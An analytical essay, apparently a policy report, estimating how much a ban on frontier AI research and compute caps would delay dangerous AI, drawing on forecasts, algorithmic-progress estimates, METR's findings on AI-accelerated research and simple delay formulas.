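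Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core idea means quick development. He says a 30-page guide could cover the essentials of a modern language model, but working them out took years of research. Go programs took years to progress through the range of human ability, and he estimates that going from a skilled player's level to far beyond the best human's required 30 to 300 times more computing power.

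Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. People copying the algorithm should therefore get partial successes too. There might be twenty separate innovations to find, each producing a smarter AI. Someone else replied that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, but if you copy a modern one piece by piece, it may do nothing until you add the last piece. Both arguments are plausible, and they lead to opposite conclusions about how much warning to expect.

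A more basic objection is that if language models stall, there is no special reason to expect a replacement soon, because neuroscientists have long been looking for the brain's algorithm. Greenblatt partly agrees. If the current wave of progress fizzled, he would put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at around 20 percent. He goes that high partly because computing has become so cheap. By his rough estimate, a training run that uses as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later.

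One of Byrnes's premises was that language models would remain research aids, in the same class as code editors, and never become anything like autonomous researchers. That premise is now weaker, because within eighteen months they had become much more than research aids, at least in mathematics.

### The Riemann hypothesis

If a far better kind of AI is possible, Byrnes wrote in 2025, perhaps nobody has found it because it is just hard to find. He conceded that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years. But he pointed out that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, even though a proof would bring a million-dollar prize and lasting fame.

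On 20 November 2026, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day. The work had taken about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Almost nobody outside the work expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the forecasts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Just before the announcement, the estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than the site showed. Terence Tao, perhaps the world's most respected mathematician, suggested 2050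 just 35 days before the proof came out, when Alpöge had already been working on it for about a week. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that professional-grade forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

There was a public sign on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians saw as a stepping stone to the full hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* quotes Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, who had never expected to see even that in his lifetime. He said that OpenAI's proof combined many things people had toyed with but never put together. He was even more shocked when the full hypothesis was settled six weeks later.

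When the tools are changing, then, a long record of failure is weak evidence that a discovery is far off. Mathematicians' 167 years of failed attempts showed how hard the problem was for people working without AI, but revealed little about how hard it would be for Alpöge with Claude. Likewise, the failure of many clever people to find the missing AI breakthrough is weak evidence that it is far off.

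This case doesn't show that every hard discovery is closer than it looks. People remember it because it was a surprise, and they hear less about problems that stayed unsolved for as long as everybody expected. Mowshowitz reports that a betting market on whether someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 went from 5 percent to over 50 percent within a week, which he considers an overreaction. The proof also doesn't show how near superintelligence is. Understanding AI cautions that the ability behind it may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

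A solution to the Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to recognise. Mathematicians had an exact statement of what they wanted, and computers could check the answer within a day. Nobody can describe the missing AI breakthrough that precisely, and the only way to test a candidate may be to train a system with it. A frontier AI model brought the Riemann hypothesis within reach, and a strict ban would have stopped Anthropic from building that model.

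Alessandro Masullo released his own draft proof on the same day as Alpöge. He had worked on it for nearly 12 years without AI, according to bdnews24's *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI* (2026), and his former supervisor found the draft credible, though incomplete. If it holds up, one man with ordinary resources was also close to proving the hypothesis, and hardly anyone knew. AI research under a ban would be different, because mathematics needs no large computers and Masullo's research was legal.

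### Putting numbers on nearness

Since even experts can be wrong by decades, anyone judging a ban should estimate the remaining work as a probability distribution. A single best guess can hide the cases that matter most. In 2024, Metaculus asked when an AI working independently would solve a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a journal. As of June 2026, the median answer from 17 forecasters was December 2035, but they also gave a 26.5 percent chance that it would happen before 2030 and a similar chance that it would take until after August 2045.

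An estimate of how near the discovery is needs a specific target, such as AI that can do AI research without people, or a training method that works below a particular compute cap. The estimate also needs to be dated, because AI has been changing the pace of research.

It then helps to estimate each route separately. Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that today's methods are enough and that a new kind of AI is needed. These made-up figures show how to combine the two:

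| Remaining work | If today's methods are enough | If a new kind of AI is needed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |
| 1 to 10 years | 50% | 35% | 42.5% |
| Over 10 years | 10% | 60% | 35% |

New evidence should shift the spread according to how much more likely that evidence would be if the discovery were near than if it were not. In this example, the odds that less than a year of work remains are 22.5 to 77.5. If a laboratory published a result that was twice as likely with the discovery that close as with it further away, the odds would double and the probability would rise from 22.5 percent to about 37 percent.

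A publication ban like the one in the MIRI draft would hide much of this evidence from the public, though officials who interviewed researchers might still learn some of it.

| Observation | What it suggests | Under a ban on publication |
|---|---|---|
| A stepping-stone result, like the quasi-Riemann proof | Nearer | Hidden, unless someone reports it to the authorities |
| Several groups reach similar results independently | Nearer | Hidden, though interviews might reveal it |
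| A small prototype does something that language models cannot | Much nearer, if Byrnes is right | Hidden |
| New methods need less computing power for the same ability | Nearer, especially under a compute cap | Mostly hidden |
| Existing models turn out to be better at AI research than people thought | Nearer | Visible wherever people can still run and test them |
| Well-funded attempts keep failing | Further away, if the tools have not changed | Hidden, and hard to tell from a lack of attempts |
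| Leading researchers disappear from view, or chips go missing | A possible secret project | Partly visible to enforcement agencies |

If no new results appeared for three years after such a ban, it would be hard to tell whether the research had stopped or continued in private. Estimates of how near the discovery is should therefore vary more widely as the ban goes on, unless inspectors have some independent way of knowing how much work is still being done.

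## How fast committed researchers could work under a ban

AI research depends on people, chips, shared results and, increasingly, AI models. A ban would take away some of each, and how much that slowed research would depend on how much the lost resources had contributed. A few dozen determined people could get quite far without permission if research is mostly thinking, but they would spend years waiting for results if it is mostly running experiments on large machines.

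### How many people would carry on

Yudkowsky and Soares give the best-known estimate of deterrence, guessing that outlawing publication would stop perhaps 99.9 percent of people. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, they reason that few people commit crimes that seriously upset police and intelligence agencies around the world. That reasoning is plausible, but it would equally support a figure of 99 percent.

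A ban that deterred 99 percent of researchers would leave ten times as many at work as one that deterred 99.9 percent. Among the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, that would be 50 people rather than five. Among the 70,000 people who attend the main conferences, it would be 700 rather than 70.

Even if a law stopped researchers from publishing, they could still work at home. They would work slowly, though, because they wouldn't see anyone else's results, and isolated groups would have to repeat one another's discoveries and mistakes.

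Yudkowsky and Soares mention people in the industry who proudly say that humanity should die out in favour of AI, and who might continue the research whatever anyone else says. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an essay against the Statement on Superintelligence, takes a milder position. Its author belongs to a group who see creating superintelligent "mind children" as a cosmic destiny and duty, and who therefore feel bound to oppose any ban. The author also expects a Western ban to hand the research to China, rogue states and criminals, but doesn't promise to break a ban and admits that the group has little power.

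The people committed enough to risk prison may not have the skills for frontier research, and no survey shows how many do.

### What people can discover with a few chips

The main evidence on chips comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, a study by Peter Barnett of MIRI. It covers 36 pre-training techniques used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each technique, Barnett estimated how much computing was used for the experiments published in the paper that introduced it.

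The total computation is often small. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and ran on one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. One H100 running at half its top speed could repeat all the experiments in about a day.

A limit equal to the computing used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half of the 36 techniques. The cap of eight H100s would also have ruled out about half. Nine techniques needed almost no training because they only make the same calculation run faster, which a short test can confirm. A short test can still need many chips. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across a cluster, needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

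Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures leave out failed experiments and the larger tests that often came later, so developing these techniques took more compute than he counted. But researchers with few chips would also waste less compute. They could run smaller experiments, stop the hopeless ones early and keep their machines running for longer.

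The computing used to develop new techniques has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among those that needed substantial training. If that continued until 2028, the typical technique would take about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty forbids training altogether. This growth probably overstates what researchers need, since those with bigger clusters run bigger experiments.

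Counting techniques also ignores how much they differ in value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, measures each technique by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing the old method needs to match the new one. Its finding that small computers benefit less comes from experiments with small transformers and small LSTMs, an older design that reads text one step at a time.

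The techniques in the study give a projected combined gain of about 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the level that the study's trend for notable models reaches in 2023. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, and the 2022 "Chinchilla" correction, which better balances a model's size with the amount of data it learns from, contributes a factor of 3.7. All the other techniques together contribute a factor of only about 2.6.

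Gundlach and colleagues conclude that an idea which helps only at large scale may look mediocre or even harmful in a small test, so people without large machines could discard it. On this view, a compute cap makes discoveries harder to recognise as well as less useful.

One critic replied in an online debate that the transformer and mixture-of-experts both began in tiny experiments. (Mixture-of-experts is a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text.) The critic argued that a small experiment only has to show that the benefit is coming, not produce it in full, and that researchers can often see this by training a series of small models and following the trend.

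The transformer's history supports the critic, because researchers didn't need a data centre to see that it was promising. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) notes that the smaller model in the original transformer paper took about 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP to train. That model translated English into German at least as well as a rival that had taken more than 20 times as much compute to train.

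Even so, Sanderson and colleagues class the transformer as a compute-dependent advance, meaning that its main benefits appear with large amounts of computing. Compute-independent advances help about equally at every scale. In tests on small language models of two sizes, the compute-independent techniques together gave gains of up to 3.5-fold, while compute-dependent techniques made the smaller model worse and made little difference to the larger one. The critic objected that the only compute-dependent technique tested was multi-query attention, which is designed to save memory when a finished model runs, so its failure to improve training proves little.

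A compute cap would probably keep committed researchers from noticing some good ideas, but it would do little to stop them from finding a single great one. Large advances are the easiest to notice in a small test, and the claim that a discovery is already close is about a large advance. The critic raised the same point as a reason for caution, because famous breakthroughs are not typical of progress.

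### How fast algorithms were improving

To interpret a remaining pace of one tenth, we need to know how fast research moved before the ban. The most commonly quoted figure for algorithmic progress is about threefold a year.

There are two common ways to measure how quickly AI models come to need less computing for the same performance. One is to choose a test score and track the least computing any model needed to reach it each year. The other is to fit a formula relating computing, release date and performance to data on many models. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviews both in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The error bars on the main estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and a few attempts with very little data gave absurd results such as 30,000-fold. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

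Ho finds one implication of his own guess hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, yet their designs don't look that different. He thinks that better data explains much of the gap, and that a few old ideas whose benefits have grown explain much of the rest.

Byrnes (2026) goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimating that the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He believes the usual method counts the transformer repeatedly. If the transformer were ten times more valuable at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, that method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years even if nobody had a new idea in between.

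As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware could account for sixfold, better data for eightfold, better learning algorithms for fivefold and adjustments to particular machines for 2.5-fold. These are rough guesses that multiply to 600. Byrnes says he wrote the piece quickly and is not an expert on the subject.

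Ho's breakdown is still useful, because a ban would affect each part differently. Gains from making models bigger would end when models stopped growing. Hardware would stop getting cheaper if the ban covered chip design, as MIRI's draft does. Companies pay billions of dollars a year for data from human experts, which an underground group could not afford. The group could still use existing models to write training data for smaller ones, a method called distillation. His example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's ability with 3 percent of the training compute. But distillation mostly transfers abilities that some model already has.

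Under a ban, efficiency may therefore improve at a rate closer to Byrnes's 30 percent a year than the usual threefold, even before anyone is arrested. At that rate, the computing that a dangerous model needs would take about 26 years to fall a thousandfold, instead of six. However, Ho points out that models improved a good deal in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the lower figure.

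### Steady progress, jumps and new paradigms

Scher and colleagues worry about slow, steady progress because it would shrink the clusters inspectors have to find. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, their draft's limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to drop to about five after one year and below one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

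They also fear a sudden jump like the transformer, which they credit with a 7.2-fold gain, or about two years of progress at a rate of threefold a year. The third danger they name is a new paradigm, such as the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects.

The 7.2-fold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others, though Gundlach and colleagues take 60-fold from the same paper. Sanderson and colleagues estimate 20- to 50-fold from the original translation results. Gundlach and colleagues measured gains of about 8-fold to 29-fold in their experiments on small models, and they put the gain at about 77-fold at 2017 computing levels. Much of the disagreement is about scale. The small-model figures are the most relevant to a secret group with a handful of chips, and even those gains amount to two or three years of ordinary progress.

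Of these dangers, a ban should slow steady progress the most, because that progress consists of small contributions from many people and would suffer as they left. A jump needs only one successful group. If a ban removes nine tenths of the attempts, jumps should become about ten times rarer, but any that happen will be as large as before. The same holds for a new paradigm, except that the chip limits would do even less to prevent it.

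### Forecasts for slower growth in computing

Nobody has tested a ban, but two groups have modelled what would happen if computing power grew more slowly. One forecast uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A model with a time horizon of one hour has a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months.

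Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithms improve according to a standard formula from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> E<sup>λ</sup>

A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the computing power used for experiments. The number β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a constant rate, A soon settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. As training compute grows too, the time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of computing, so if computing grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

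They apply this to OpenAI's own plans, under which its computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. A model that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, four years later than under the old trend. The delay would be seven years for a model that succeeds 80 percent of the time.

This is a forecast of slower investment, and a ban would do more than slow investment. If E stopped growing altogether, the formula implies that algorithms would improve forever, but by a smaller percentage each year, which is close to a mathematical form of the slowing claim.

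The model's weak point is its assumption that experiments, not labour, limit research. This rules out an explosion in which AI researchers improve AI on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues found that adding human labour to the formula made little difference. Halving the growth of computing then slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. They also checked part of the model against the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found a good fit, though they don't consider it decisive.

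The other forecast uses the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts when AI will reach milestones such as full automation of coding (the "Automated Coder"). Under one set of its authors' assumptions, coding is fully automated in 2030 and superintelligence follows 1.33 years later. When one of the modellers reran it with no growth in computing for training or experiments after the start of 2027, full automation of coding moved to 2039, and superintelligence took well over five more years.

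The timing of the freeze matters a lot. When the modeller froze growth at the start of 2029 instead, the Automated Coder arrived in March 2031, only about a year late. A freeze stops companies from adding chips but lets them keep those they have, and by 2029 they would have far more. In the 2027 run, progress towards the Automated Coder slowed to about a quarter of its previous speed, even though companies kept all their staff and chips.

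### Putting people and chips together

A strict ban would leave researchers with fewer people and chips than they have now. Figures in the two models give a rough idea of the effect. The AI Futures modeller assumes that ten times as much computing for experiments raises research output 2.5-fold, and that 100 times as many people raise it two- or threefold. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour about two thirds of the weight in research and experiments one third.

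The table shows the remaining pace of research that each set of figures implies if a ban removes 99.9 percent of an input. It uses threefold for the AI Futures figure on people and assumes, for the OpenAI estimate, that halving both inputs would halve the pace.

| What the ban removes | Remaining pace, AI Futures figures | Remaining pace, OpenAI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% of people | 1/5 | 1/100 |
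| 99.9% of computing for experiments | 1/16 | 1/10 |
| Both | 1/80 | 1/1,000 |

The modellers chose their figures to describe modest changes to today's companies, so applying them to a thousandfold cut is a large extrapolation. The two columns give roughly similar figures for chips but differ twentyfold for people, because the AI Futures modeller thinks the quality of researchers matters much more than their number. If that is right, the 99.9 percent guess is less important than it seems, and a ban's effect would depend heavily on whether a few exceptional people obeyed it.

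The table also leaves out secrecy, which would slow everyone who remained, and help from AI, which would speed them up.

### Whether AI models could replace the missing people

In July 2026, METR published an experiment that used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. By March 2026 the record was under 86 seconds. The contest is a good small-scale example of research with few chips, and it has already produced one method that developers have adopted widely, the Muon optimizer.

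From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that each further 1 percent gain takes a person about 16 hours of work, or very roughly $2,500. METR then spent more than $10,000 running AI agents on the same problem. The better agents beat people on small budgets, but people were better value beyond a budget of at most $3,000.

The older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, only mistook random variation for progress. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70 percent of the best models' changes. Extra spending brought smaller and smaller gains, apparently because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. In most runs, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost. The agents ran these experiments on four clusters of H100s, more wastefully than an underground group could afford.

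The figures for human researchers are less favorable to a ban. At 16 hours of work for each 1 percent cut in training time, one person could halve the training time in about 1,100 hours, or seven months of full-time work. By some measures, people have made NanoGPT 700 times more efficient since GPT-2. That is in tension with the claim that algorithms barely improve at small scale, although part of the gain comes from fitting the program to particular chips. The contributors also work in the open and build on one another's records, which a ban on publication would prevent, but this kind of progress doesn't need thousands of people.

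By the autumn, AI was contributing more, at least at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Staff with the best internal model said that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such self-reports are unreliable, and if everyone at the company were really 12 times as productive, its models would probably have improved more than twice as fast.

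The result surprised many people who follow the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year. The result also counts against forecasts that tie progress to computing power alone, though METR's finding concerned training compute and the forecasts also include compute used for experiments.

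Google DeepMind's October safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, by contrast, found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, according to the Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code, but people still had to correct about 88 percent of changes. People also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training had gone wrong. Argon solved only about half of an internal set of research tasks.

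DeepMind's evidence is weaker than its conclusion suggests. The report drew on a survey of 12 senior staff. An internal index of 92 tests had risen about 30 percent faster since April than before, a difference that was not statistically significant but could still be real. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that at the end of November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited its faster progress to AI that helps to develop its successors. Overall, the evidence favours a real speed-up, at least at Anthropic, and it may have reached DeepMind later.

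Both companies still depend on people for the most important steps. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though the pace could rise further by default. So the models of late 2026 could replace many of the assistants a ban would remove, but they could not yet replace the person who decides what to try.

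Committed researchers might not have those models. As of early November, Anthropic had not released the systems behind its speed-up. Unless someone leaked the weights, an underground group would have only openly released models and those it could access through a company's service, where the company could watch for forbidden work.

Even if the group did get a model good enough to replace all the missing people, it would still lack chips. In the table, restoring the people but not the computing power raises the remaining pace from between 1/1,000 and 1/80 to between 1/16 and 1/10. Even that range is too high, because the model would need chips to run as well as chips for its experiments. The critic in the online debate guessed that a fivefold cut in computing power would slow human research by a factor of about 2 and fully automated research by a factor of about 3.5.

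Adding more copies of a model may not help much either. In a July 2026 report on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers could be held up by the difficulty of dividing and recombining their work. A group with 16 chips would run out of computing power long before it had that problem. A state with a hidden data centre could run many copies of a capable model and test their ideas at scale, so it could still work many times as fast as a group in a basement.

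## Working out the length of the delay

Nobody knows how near the discovery is or how fast committed researchers would work under a ban, but we can calculate the delay that any pair of guesses implies. The inputs below are illustrative unless a source is named, and readers can substitute their own.

### Dividing the work by the pace

If research continues at a steady fraction of its old speed, then:

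arrival time = remaining work ÷ remaining pace

The arrival time runs from the day the ban begins. To get the delay, subtract the time the work would have taken anyway.

| Remaining work | Arrival at 25% of the old pace | Arrival at 5% of the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 months | 20 months |
| 1 year | 4 years | 20 years |
| 5 years | 20 years | 100 years |

If a ban slows research to 5 percent of its usual pace, it delays a discovery that is one month away by 19 months, and one that is five years away by 95 years. Two people who agree about how well a ban would work can therefore disagree about whether it would cause a short delay or come close to prevention, because they disagree about how near the discovery is.

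More elaborate forecasts follow the same pattern. Whitfill and colleagues found longer delays for more distant milestones, because more of the progress toward them would come after computing growth had slowed.

Even a near discovery can take a long time to arrive if research is very slow. The rough estimates of pace under a ban that removes 99.9 percent of both people and computing were between 1/80 and 1/1,000 of normal. At that pace, one month of work would take between 6 years 8 months and 83 years, though the estimates of pace were a large extrapolation.

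### Using a spread of beliefs

A forecaster who is unsure how much work remains can combine the rows of the table. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance that the discovery is one month away, 40 percent that it is a year away and 40 percent that it is five years away. The chance that it has arrived by a given date is then:

| | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
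|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ban, 25% pace | 20% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Ban, 5% pace | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Without a ban, the discovery is certain within five years, but a ban that holds research to 5 percent of its old pace lowers the chance to 20 percent, even within ten years.

If research under the ban moves at 5 percent of its ordinary pace, ten years of it amount to six months of ordinary research. The chance that the discovery arrives during those ten years is therefore the chance that six months of ordinary research would have been enough. A forecaster can estimate that chance without knowing anything about the ban.

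At a 5 percent pace, the average arrival time is 48 years, mostly because of the cases that take a century. Even so, the discovery has a one-in-five chance of arriving within two years.

In this example, the danger of an early discovery also passes. If nobody has made the discovery two years into the ban, it was not one month away, and the next possible date is 18 years off. But that inference depends on knowing how fast research continued under the ban. If the committed researchers spent those two years in hiding and did no work, the discovery could still be one month of work away.

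### From people to pace

A law acts on people and chips, so a forecast of its effect needs a way to get from the effort that remains to the pace that remains. The usual formula is:

remaining pace = (share of effort remaining)<sup>ε</sup>

The exponent ε measures how strongly output responds to effort. If Yudkowsky and Soares's 99.9 percent guess is right, a ban would leave 0.1 percent of the effort. If ε is 1, output is proportional to effort, so research would continue at 0.1 percent of its previous pace, and one month of remaining work would take 83 years. If ε is 1/2, output is proportional to the square root of effort, so the pace would be about 3 percent, and the same work would take 32 months.

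In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies this kind of formula to computing power. With an exponent of 1/2, a company that quadruples its computing for research doubles its research speed. The AI Futures modeller assumes that ten times the computing for experiments raises output 2.5-fold, which implies an exponent of about 0.4. Both figures describe companies free to operate.

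Crowding is the main reason to expect an exponent below 1. When thousands of people work on the same problem, many of them try the same ideas, and the later arrivals work on less promising ones. If most of them leave, much of the lost work is duplicate work, so the pace of research falls proportionally less than the headcount.

Lost collaboration has the opposite effect. Researchers use one another's results, code and criticism, and a ban on publication takes these away even from those who stay. Each remaining researcher then gets less done, which could push the exponent above 1. If it were 1.2, 0.1 percent of the effort would give only 0.025 percent of the pace.

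Crowding probably matters more under a mild ban that leaves a large, open community at work, while lost collaboration probably matters more under a strict ban that leaves scattered groups in hiding. An exponent estimated from today's companies may therefore understate the effect of a strict ban.

The exponent also determines how much the guess about deterrence matters. If a ban stops 99 percent of the effort instead of 99.9 percent, the pace is ten times higher when output is proportional to effort, but only about three times higher when output grows with the square root of effort.

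Computing power needs a slightly different calculation, because researchers use it both to find better methods and to train models with them. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* does this calculation with a modified version of the AI Futures Model. If a company loses nine tenths of its computing power, progress at first slows tenfold. It then partly recovers, as better methods get more out of the remaining chips. Over the whole period, progress is about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. The harder new methods are to find, the closer the slowdown stays to tenfold. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

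A commenter on that post had modelled military strikes that removed 90 percent of the leading laboratory's computing power and damaged the chip supply chain. In the model, the strikes delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years, but by only six months if they came just before training would have finished.

### How long a compute cap lasts

Even if everyone obeys a compute cap, better methods may eventually let someone train a dangerous system without exceeding it. The time this takes is:

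years until the cap fails = log(computing needed ÷ cap) ÷ log(yearly fall in the need)

Suppose that a dangerous system needs 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP when the ban begins, and that the cap is 10<sup>24</sup>, as in MIRI's draft treaty. The cap fails once the compute needed has fallen a thousandfold, which takes 6.3 years at the commonly quoted rate of threefold a year. If the ban slows progress so that a threefold fall takes four years instead of one, the compute needed falls by a factor of only 1.32 a year and the cap lasts about 25 years.

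Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the transformer brought a 7.2-fold gain. One sudden gain of that size would make the cap fail 1.8 years sooner at the faster rate of steady progress and about 7 years sooner at the slower rate. Both are 29 percent of the time the cap would otherwise have lasted, so a single breakthrough can remove more years when a government has slowed steady progress more. If the breakthrough came during the last seven years of the slower case, the cap would fail at once.

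Ho and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 3.3- to 45.7-fold for the transformer's gain. At the slower rate, a gain in that range would shorten the cap's delay by 4 to 14 years.

The starting figure of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP is a guess that danger begins a little beyond today's largest models. Epoch AI dates the first notable model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to February 2025 and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Each tenfold change in the starting figure moves the date the cap fails by 2.1 years at the faster rate and 8.4 years at the slower one. If Byrnes is right that brain-like AI could reach human level with about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, this cap would not protect against it even on the first day.

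The yearly rate is at least as uncertain. This table applies several estimates to the same thousandfold gap:

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Basis | Cap fails after | Time lost to a 7.2-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-fold | MIRI, higher estimate for catching up | 1.7 years | 6 months |
| 20-fold | MIRI, overall expectation for catching up | 2.3 years | 8 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 3 years | 10 months |
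| 3-fold | Commonly quoted rate | 6.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 1.9-fold | Forethought, at a fixed small scale | 11 years | 3.1 years |
| 1.32-fold | A quarter of the 3-fold rate | 25 years | 7.2 years |

Only the last row accounts for any effect of a ban on research. The other rows show how long the cap would last if people could keep looking for better methods as they do now.

The two highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how quickly developers learn to match an existing model with less computing. According to the full post, this can be faster than progress at the frontier, because developers can distil the stronger model and already know that the goal is possible. The measurements are also noisy. The yearly fall in the computing needed ranged from hardly anything to many thousandfold, depending on the level of ability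 and on which models the analysis included. A critic also objected that newer models may be better prepared for the tests.

Those rates are most relevant if someone has already built a dangerous system when the ban begins. Others could then copy its abilities, and a thousandfold cap might fail in about two years. If nobody has built one, there is nothing to copy, and the slower rates are a better guide.

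A cap might also take longer to fail, because many past improvements helped small training runs much less than large ones. The research organisation Forethought, in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, cites estimates that methods became about 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but only 155 times more efficient at a fixed 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. At that fixed size, efficiency doubled every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of the smaller gain came from the transformer, so progress without another invention of that kind would have been much slower still. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than the threefold rate suggests, and that the case for restricting research is correspondingly weaker.

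Ho and colleagues are also cautious about their 22,000-fold estimate. They never saw a gain of even 10,000-fold directly in their data, and they found no compelling evidence that applying every modern improvement could make extremely small models match much larger ones.

The discovery can also come some time after a cap fails, because someone still has to find the right method and train the system. Training at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take two years on 16 H100s. If researchers find the method while the cap holds, they may be unable to use it yet. If committed researchers make a breakthrough after 20 months that cuts the computing needed by 7.2-fold, they must still wait until year 18 to use it within the cap, assuming the slower rate of steady progress. If the breakthrough cuts the need a thousandfold, they can start training immediately.

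### Luck, dead ends and weaker enforcement

The first formula treats a year of remaining work as exactly a year, but research is less predictable. One simple way to include luck is to give every month of work the same chance of success. The chance of a discovery by a given date is then:

1 − e<sup>−(work done ÷ average work needed)</sup>

If the average work needed is one year and the pace is 5 percent, the average arrival time is still 20 years. But researchers now have a 39 percent chance of succeeding within ten years, compared with zero under the first formula.

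Allowing for luck greatly changes the chances calculated from the earlier spread of beliefs. If one month, one year and five years are average times to discovery without a ban, rather than fixed times, the chance of discovery within ten years under the ban rises from 20 percent to 39 percent. The chance within five years without a ban falls from 100 percent to 85 percent. The ban still makes a large difference, but a smaller one than with fixed times.

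A ban that leaves fewer groups working delays a discovery more when many approaches are dead ends. If only one of ten possible approaches works and each takes a group a month to test, ten groups working at once finish in a month. A single group has to test the approaches one after another, which takes 5.5 months on average and ten at worst.

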